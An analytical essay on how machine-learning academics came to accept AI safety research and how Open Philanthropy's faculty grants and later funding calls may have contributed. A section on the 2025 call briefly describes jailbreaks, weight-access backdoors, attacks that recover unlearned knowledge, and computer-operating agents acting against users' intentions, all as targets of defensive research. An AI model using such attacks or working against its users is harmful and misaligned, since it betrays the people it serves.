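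### What researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research organization co-founded by Katja Grace, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. More than 2,700 people who had recently published in leading venues responded in 2023. Pillay (2024) reported in Time that their views of the future varied widely but that they agreed on the need to prioritize safety research. In 2016, more than 60% of respondents rated a version of the alignment problem described by Stuart Russell as a low present concern. The two results come from different questions, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

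AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A year earlier the median had been 5%.

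That doubling may exaggerate the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and across three versions of the question only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. A slightly less worried sample would have produced a lower median.

In the same surveys, researchers also estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. It hardly moved while Open Philanthropy's first faculty grants ran, from 2017 to 2021, and the largest drop came around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

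Researchers can expect powerful AI soon without respecting research on its dangers, and their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected that the same researchers who expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 did not expect them to take over every occupation until 2116. Still, if famous professors had been gradually persuading their colleagues to take advanced AI seriously, the forecasts would probably have moved somewhat before 2022.

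Paper counts are less useful for dating the change, because Hendrycks used different definitions and conferences from Roytburg and Miller. The rise in applications to MATS is clearer evidence of growing interest, but it happened outside universities and mostly after ChatGPT was released.

In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam described the change in one department. One faculty member wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight, and four others had begun to read about existential safety. The student attributed the new interest to public attention and expected it to bring academics more money from traditional funders.

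### Krueger's explanation

David Krueger, who saw the change as a student and then as a professor, published an account of it in 2026. He wrote that safety research using existing machine learning methods gained ground slowly in the late 2010s. Interest surged from 2020 because of language models such as GPT-3, which had impressive abilities that only specialists could reliably bring out. Alignment methods were commercially valuable because they made the models do what users asked. Within a few years, researchers who had dismissed alignment as a non-issue accepted it as a central technical problem, though most still did not think it threatened human survival.

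Worry about extinction spread separately. Starting in 2021, and more so in 2022, Krueger noticed that professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had were alarmed by how well the models worked. Some asked him what they should do.

He gives grants no role in his explanation, though he received one in 2021 and might be expected to credit them. This is still one man's recollection, and he has spent more than a decade arguing for the view he says won out.

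The dates also limit how much credit we can give the grants. Nine of the fifteen main faculty grants, including all seven for adversarial robustness, came in 2021 or 2022, after the surge had begun. Only five, worth about $7.4 million, came before 2020. Those five could have contributed to the slow growth that Krueger describes in the late 2010s and prepared people for the surge. Liang had planned to study how people might give systems goals in ordinary language, and Dragan and Steinhardt had worked on learning what people value, so some academics and their students already knew the problem when companies needed models that followed instructions.

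The grants might have been worth the money even if they only made the change in attitudes happen sooner. Suppose they led 50 academics whom Open Philanthropy never paid to take up safety two years earlier than they otherwise would have. That is 100 extra years of research for $7.4 million, or about $74,000 a year, compared with about $111,000 a year for each student on Liang's grant. The 50 academics and the two years are invented figures, and nobody has identified the academics.

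Krueger's account fits less well with supporters' expectation that respectability would spread from famous professors to students. He remembers students who already wanted to work on alignment while their professors called it a waste of time, and says he had that conversation about half a dozen times at every conference. He thinks deep learning went through the same phase. If students were interested first, a grant to a professor could still help by giving them a place to do the research, but it would be meeting a demand that already existed.

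Researchers were also debating the effects of their work for reasons unrelated to language models or safety grants. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine learning researchers conducted in autumn 2019, reports that over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. Someone who became interested in the dangers of AI through such a dispute might have been receptive to safety research later.

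### Yoshua Bengio and the Montreal grant

Bengio, whose institute received its grant in 2017, is the most prominent professor the program funded. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists reputation among the reasons for such grants. Open Philanthropy hoped the programs it supported would provide leadership for the wider field and examples of safety work that drew on machine learning expertise. It also understood that many of the most talented researchers spent time in Bengio's lab before moving on, so his students could take their interest in safety elsewhere.

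Bengio was interested in safety before the grant. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a LessWrong discussion of the award, one participant said that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" when they spoke three years earlier, and thought a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave some of the credit to Krueger, then one of Bengio's graduate students, who ran safety meetups at MILA. Both accounts are secondhand, but Open Philanthropy wrote in its announcement that Bengio's views on safety already overlapped significantly with its own, which is consistent with them.

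In Montreal, a student seems to have helped interest a professor in safety research. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the professor came later, so it can't have caused that interest, but Open Philanthropy may deserve some indirect credit because it had supported the Future of Life Institute's grant competition in 2015.

Bengio also didn't need the money to keep his lab running. Google had announced $3.36 million for the same group in November 2016, according to *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The safety grant mattered more because it gave his students the chance to explore their own ideas and discuss them with Open Philanthropy's advisors and other grantees, as the funder wanted. Open Philanthropy also planned to visit Montreal and talk with Bengio after six months and then every year.

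Bengio began warning the public about catastrophic risk in 2023. He has said that ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner than before. He has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer kinds of AI. These are far larger commitments than the 2017 grant required.

Several years of conversations about safety may have helped Bengio see the implications of ChatGPT sooner. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, also spoke out in 2023, although he had not received one of the main faculty grants. A famous deep learning researcher could therefore change his mind without a grant. A grant may still have made Bengio's change of mind more likely or more productive, since he already knew people who worked on the problem.

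Open Philanthropy's later support for the institute doesn't settle whether the grants made safety research respectable. Open Philanthropy had planned to decide on renewal in 2020. Its list of grants under the institute's old name, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, shows no renewal, only another project for $237,931. But *Mila AI Safety Research* records a separate $2 million over two years under the new name. That announcement mentions neither Bengio nor any result of the first grant.

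### Who signed the 2023 statement

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The accompanying text explained that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that the list of signatories would show how many experts shared them. The statement was therefore an attempt to make worry about extinction respectable, and the signatures roughly show which professors were willing to express it.

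Eight of the 18 researchers named in the main faculty grants appear among the signatories displayed in October 2024.

| Grants | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Bengio, Dragan, Steinhardt, Maddison | Liang, Pineau, Precup, Levine, Abbeel, Tamar |
| Adversarial robustness, 2021 and 2022 | Song, Xie, Xiao | Madry, Kolter, Jia, Schmidt |
| Other, 2021 | Krueger | |

Some names on the page are hidden behind a button, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone declined to sign. Signing also doesn't prove strong belief. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) he wrote that he needed to learn not to join group statements.

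If contact with a safety funder made professors more willing to speak about extinction, those with the longest contact should have signed most often. Four of the ten funded by 2020 are on the list, almost the same rate as the three of seven who received robustness grants in 2021 or 2022. Some signers in the earlier group also needed little persuasion, since Dragan, Steinhardt and Maddison had ties to safety research or to Open Philanthropy before their faculty grants. Pineau and Precup shared the Montreal award with Bengio, but neither is listed.

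Many professors outside the program signed too. Besides Hinton, they included Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. LeCun did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. A fair comparison would need the signing rate among similar professors without grants. If that rate were 30%, at least eight of the 18 grantees would sign by chance about 14% of the time. Even a fairly large effect would therefore be hard to detect in a group this small.

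The list offers some support for the idea that a famous colleague can influence a department. Ten people at the University of Toronto, including Hinton, are listed as AI scientists, and only Maddison among them had one of the main faculty grants. Montreal's universities had received a much larger one, but only three people there have the same label: Bengio, one professor at Polytechnique Montréal and one at McGill. Colleagues may simply have forwarded the statement to each other, and the universities differ in size. Still, the faculty grants probably did not produce the cluster in Toronto.

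The best case for crediting Open Philanthropy is that it had funded two academics who helped produce the statement, one of the most visible challenges to the taboo. It had given Krueger a faculty grant and Hendrycks a fellowship. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names the center, which Hendrycks ran, as its host. But Hendrycks was already working on safety when he won his fellowship, and Krueger had been worried about extinction since before he started his studies in Montreal. The money did not give them the idea, though it may have helped them stay in research and become better known.

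### The version that left out extinction

Krueger thinks that safety research gained acceptance in mainstream machine learning by avoiding the subject of extinction, as Hendrycks had in his 2021 paper. Even in the 2020s, Krueger wrote, worried researchers would hint at their concerns and watch how others reacted before saying more. He told the committee that researchers had feared discussing extinction would hurt their careers, and that their silence had delayed public debate by years.

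Krueger's memories give little support to Hendrycks's hope that work on present risks would make the field more open to unfamiliar ones. He wrote that most researchers who took up alignment when language models became useful did not seriously engage with the risk of extinction, and that the professors who came to him in alarm were reacting to what the models could do. He also feared a stage in which developers could align AI well enough to make it very useful but not well enough to make it safe.

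Academic publishing norms also contributed to the silence, along with the choices of safety researchers and their funders. A commenter on the Amsterdam student's post pointed out that serious AI venues usually want papers that show something works or explain a known phenomenon. A paper about controlling a system that doesn't exist yet does neither, and the commenter could not imagine how a student would publish enough of them to complete a dissertation. Professors would have favored nearer problems even if Open Philanthropy had asked them to write about extinction.

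Some of those nearer problems were already respectable. The same commenter mentioned the University of York's research on safe autonomous systems and a US defense program on assuring their reliability, both part of an older tradition of safety engineering. A faculty grant for dependable machine learning could add to that tradition's prestige, but it could do much less for a student who wanted to study whether an AI system might escape human control.

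Leading researchers do now discuss more extreme risks, at least in interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. People who agree to an interview on the subject may be unusually willing to talk about it. Krueger was also again one of the investigators.

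Interviews with the professors who approached Krueger in 2021 and 2022 could reveal more about the effect of the grants than any signature count. An interviewer could ask when they first took catastrophic risk seriously, whose opinion they trusted, and whether a funded colleague had made it easier to raise the subject. If most of them named a model such as GPT-3 and none mentioned a colleague with a safety grant, the credibility argument would be much weaker.

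## How the funder changed its terms, and who else now pays academics

Open Philanthropy has received updates from its grantees that outsiders have not, so its later choices are a clue to how it judged the early faculty grants. By 2024 most of its technical safety money was going to tests of AI models, and in 2025 it published a list of problems it wanted researchers to work on. It may have come to distrust open-ended research agendas, but it may also have had too few staff to judge professors individually, or have been responding to how much language models had changed the field.

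### From open agendas to specified grants

Liang's 2017 award at Stanford had an open agenda, while a later Stanford award of $2,937,000 was for a benchmark of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The later award was larger than any of the fifteen main faculty grants.

A specified grant like this is easier to judge, because when it ends the funder can see whether the benchmark exists and whether anyone uses it. A professor also can't easily pass off her old research as a benchmark. But the funder has to pick the right product. A professor who discovers halfway through that a different test would be more useful may have to renegotiate the grant or finish the less useful one. A specified grant also doesn't guarantee new work, since the NIH's targeted calls mostly attracted scientists who already worked on something similar.

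Longterm Wiki's *Brief Analysis Of Op Technical Ai Safety Funding* reproduces an October 2024 count by LessWrong user 22tom, who spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public list of grants. 22tom found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, the grants totaled about $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and 22tom projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022.

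The count is rough because 22tom usually sorted grants by name alone and expected some errors, the year had two months left, and Open Philanthropy had not yet listed everything it had approved. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for language model benchmarks, so one decision accounts for much of the pattern. The count also covers recipients of every kind, so it can't show whether professors gained or lost funding. 22tom worried that tests would show when frightening systems had arrived but wouldn't stop anyone from building them. A developer could still decide to pay for safeguards after a bad test result, but only if someone there is willing to act on it.

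### The 2025 call for proposals

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, three times the total of the main faculty grants. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favorites. The funder set a higher bar for three areas: new kinds of language model that are easier to interpret, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people.

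None of the three is a traditional academic topic such as robustness. In fact, several descendants of the older robustness research were among the favorites. In a longer guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) narrowed these subjects by setting conditions:

| Subject | Status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) | Favorite | The model competently pursues a forbidden goal and does not merely make a mistake |
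| Backdoors (hidden triggers) | Favorite | The attacker has full access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior |
| Alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on attacks) | Favorite | The method improves the worst behavior of a single model without relying on a separate monitor |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | Ordinary | An attacker with the weights cannot recover the knowledge |

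By the time it set the condition on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy wanted robustness research to show models working toward a harmful goal over several steps, preferably when nobody had asked them to. It expected failures such as inventing a fact or misreading a request to become rarer as models improved in general. The correlation test for safety benchmarks rests on similar reasoning. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its 2021 robustness grants are too brief to show whether those projects would have met the jailbreak condition.

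For unlearning, Open Philanthropy favored a test in which researchers try to remove a set of facts from a model, then give attackers the weights and some of those facts. The attackers use these to try to restore the model's knowledge, and the researchers check whether it can now answer questions about the remaining facts. If it can, the method only hid the knowledge. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods failed completely. Professors can describe many projects as unlearning, but to pass this test, their method has to keep attackers from recovering the knowledge.

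The 21 areas do not include fairness or ordinary confidence calibration, though Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside the list. Its higher bar for conceptual work and new ideas partly supports the LessWrong critic's accusation that it preferred research it could easily assess, but the list did include theoretical work on how models generalize. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its choices were biased toward subjects its evaluators knew.

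In the call, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it had "seen many researchers switch into safety research and produce impactful work". It gave no names or numbers and did not say whether grants had caused the switches, and it was trying to attract applications. Still, it encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, which it would hardly have done if it regarded outsiders as a waste of money. It also offered start-up money for new academic labs, which would go to early-career professors rather than the established faculty it had courted in 2017.

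Several of the resulting grants went to universities. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025) records $584,108 for Virginia Smith and Steven Wu to develop unlearning methods. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University* records $484,000 for Sijia Liu, two professors at other universities and three graduate students to work on the same problem. Huan Sun at Ohio State won two grants, the university's first from the call, according to its institute TDAI (2025). One was to study how AI systems that operate computers can go against a user's intentions even when their input is harmless, which is very close to the research the funder wanted on jailbreaks.

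There seems to be no published count of the call's university grants, so these examples can't show what share of the money academics received. Some of it went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million for the lab to collaborate with outside researchers, who may include academics.

The two unlearning grants last two years each, half as long as Liang's first award. A short grant lets the funder change direction sooner, but it covers less than half of a typical PhD. A professor who takes on a student with this money has to find more before the student finishes, perhaps from a funder with different interests. Specified grants of this length are therefore better suited to solving technical problems than to training people.

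Open Philanthropy also kept making broad grants. In May 2025 it gave $1,650,000 over three years for research led by Scott Aaronson. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* describes the research as covering several topics where AI safety meets computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. In April it gave $743,500 for Christopher Potts's work on interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University*. The large computing grant to Steinhardt's lab also came in May. Open Philanthropy may have kept funding open agendas for people whose judgment it trusted and used the call to reach people it didn't know. That would be a sensible response to the worry about relabeling, but the announcements don't give the reasons.

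### The shortage of grantmakers

A change in what a funder pays for can also reflect whether its staff have time to read proposals. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who had recently taken on much of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why she had not contacted some promising academics. Steinhardt had sent her a list of people to approach in November and December 2022. She was interested, but she was working full-time on proposals from people who had lost funding when FTX collapsed. Cotra thought she should have contacted at least a few of the academics by February.

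She had not decided against anyone Steinhardt considered an obvious choice. But they disagreed about how good academic culture is at finding the truth and how much academic research had contributed to alignment, and she thought this had probably led her to give his list lower priority. Steinhardt suspected Open Philanthropy of a bias against academia. He was well placed to judge the people on his list, but he was not neutral, because he was a professor and had a grant from Open Philanthropy himself.

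Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical research grants. Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this part of the funder's work. He added that he and his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More staff might have found only a few more of these, but they could also have helped new projects start. A professor who has never considered safety research won't have a proposal ready. Someone first has to talk to her about the problem, as Open Philanthropy did with Liang before his first full grant, and that takes staff time.

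Open Philanthropy made fewer academic grants after 2022 and named no new class of fellows, but the shortage of grantmakers makes it hard to tell why. It may have found its academic grants disappointing, or a single overworked grantmaker may have thought they had gone well but lacked the time to make more.

One way around the shortage was to pay another group to choose the recipients. In *Grantmaking*, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI describes using $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI too lacked the capacity to evaluate many proposals, and considered only people nominated by experts with a strong record. Recipients include researchers at Berkeley, Maryland and ETH Zurich, where Florian Tramèr has a broad project on robustness that covers poisoned training data, stolen models and hidden instructions. Nominations save time but favor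 people the safety community already knows, so they are a poor way to find outsiders.

The funder now has more staff. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* names four members of its technical safety team who mentor junior grantmakers, and says the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. If the team still funds few established professors, a lack of staff time will explain that less well than it did in 2023.

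### Training programs and nonprofit labs

A donor deciding whether to fund a professor also needs to know what the money would buy elsewhere. There appears to be no published estimate comparing the cost-effectiveness of these faculty grants with that of training programs or nonprofit labs, and the available figures are mostly prices.

According to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, Open Philanthropy gave MATS a two-year grant of $23,648,000 in May 2025, though the entry failed the site's own source check. If the figure is right, this one grant to a training program was nearly 1.8 times the total of the main faculty grants. Dividing it by the number of participants would give the cost per place but, as with the fellowship, not the cost of each additional safety researcher.

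Training programs compete with professors for money, but some of the newcomers they train go on to a PhD and need advisors. The more a donor spends on training, the more useful it is to have another professor willing to advise these students.

Nonprofit labs compete with universities more directly because both do research. In 2023 a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood could earn about $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with about $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area. Funding students appears cheap by comparison, but some of them would have done the same work without the money.

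Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit costs a funder $300,000 a year in salary and overhead, and 90% of the work would not happen without the money. Each additional year of safety research then costs about $333,000. At the rate of Liang's first grant, a student costs $111,000 a year. If the grant redirects 40% of the student's work to safety, an additional year of safety research costs about $278,000, slightly less than at the nonprofit. If it redirects 20%, the cost rises to $555,000. The costs are equal when the grant redirects a third of the work.

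The $300,000 and the 90% are invented, and the comparison assumes that a year of either person's research is worth the same. A student's year may be worth less, because students also take courses, teach, and write a dissertation. If a year at the nonprofit is worth twice as much, the students' redirected share has to be two-thirds for the university to match it. The calculation also leaves out the value of training students, which favors the university. A donor who valued a new researcher at even $100,000 could reverse the result in many cases.

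### Other funders in 2026

Professors have far more places to apply for funding than they did in 2017. The original version of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) also directed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and three programs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy's joint program with NSF has closed, but governments and foundations have since offered more funding.

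The British institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research and is open to academics. The grant-search service Granted puts the program at £27 million and expected a second round to open in summer 2026. It says the first round favored projects that could produce measurable advances, rather than purely theoretical ones. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about insularity wrote that the institute had a £15 million program and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. Neither source is official, and the two amounts may describe different stages of the program.

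Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers grants on the scale of the largest faculty awards. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. Schmidt Sciences is also involved in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a call for research on the safety of many AI systems acting together. Universities can apply, but overhead can't exceed 10% on projects that Schmidt pays for. Some universities may be reluctant to accept this limit, which is even lower than the Future of Life Institute's in 2015.

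The original funder, Coefficient Giving, has grown the most. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and that it expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 26 times what the fifteen main faculty grants cost over six years.

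With this much money available, another foundation might have paid for the same professor. Let *p* be the chance of that, *V* the value of her project, and *N* the value of whatever the other foundation would support with the money it saved. One more grant then adds

((1 − *p*) × *V*) + (*p* × *N*).

Suppose an academic's project is worth 100 units and there is an even chance that another foundation would pay for it. If that foundation has nothing else worth supporting, a new grant adds only 50 units on average. If it would spend the money it saves on a project worth 90, the new grant adds 95. The value of a new grant therefore depends less on the number of other funders than on the quality of the projects they are turning away.

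The evidence on that point conflicts. The reader's comment about the British program implies that good projects went without money, while Favaloro had found few that were ready to fund. Both could be right, because an open competition gives professors a reason to write proposals that wouldn't exist for a grantmaker looking for finished plans. But funding has grown much faster than the number of professors can, and each can supervise only so many students, so at some point additional grants will mostly help funders compete for the same people.

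If the British institute did turn down good projects for lack of money, its list of them would be valuable to another donor, because experts have already judged the proposals and this would save scarce staff time. A donor with enough money for half of the projects could choose them by lottery and then follow all the labs, funded or not. Comparing the two groups would give the first direct measurement of how much safety research a grant to a machine learning professor adds.
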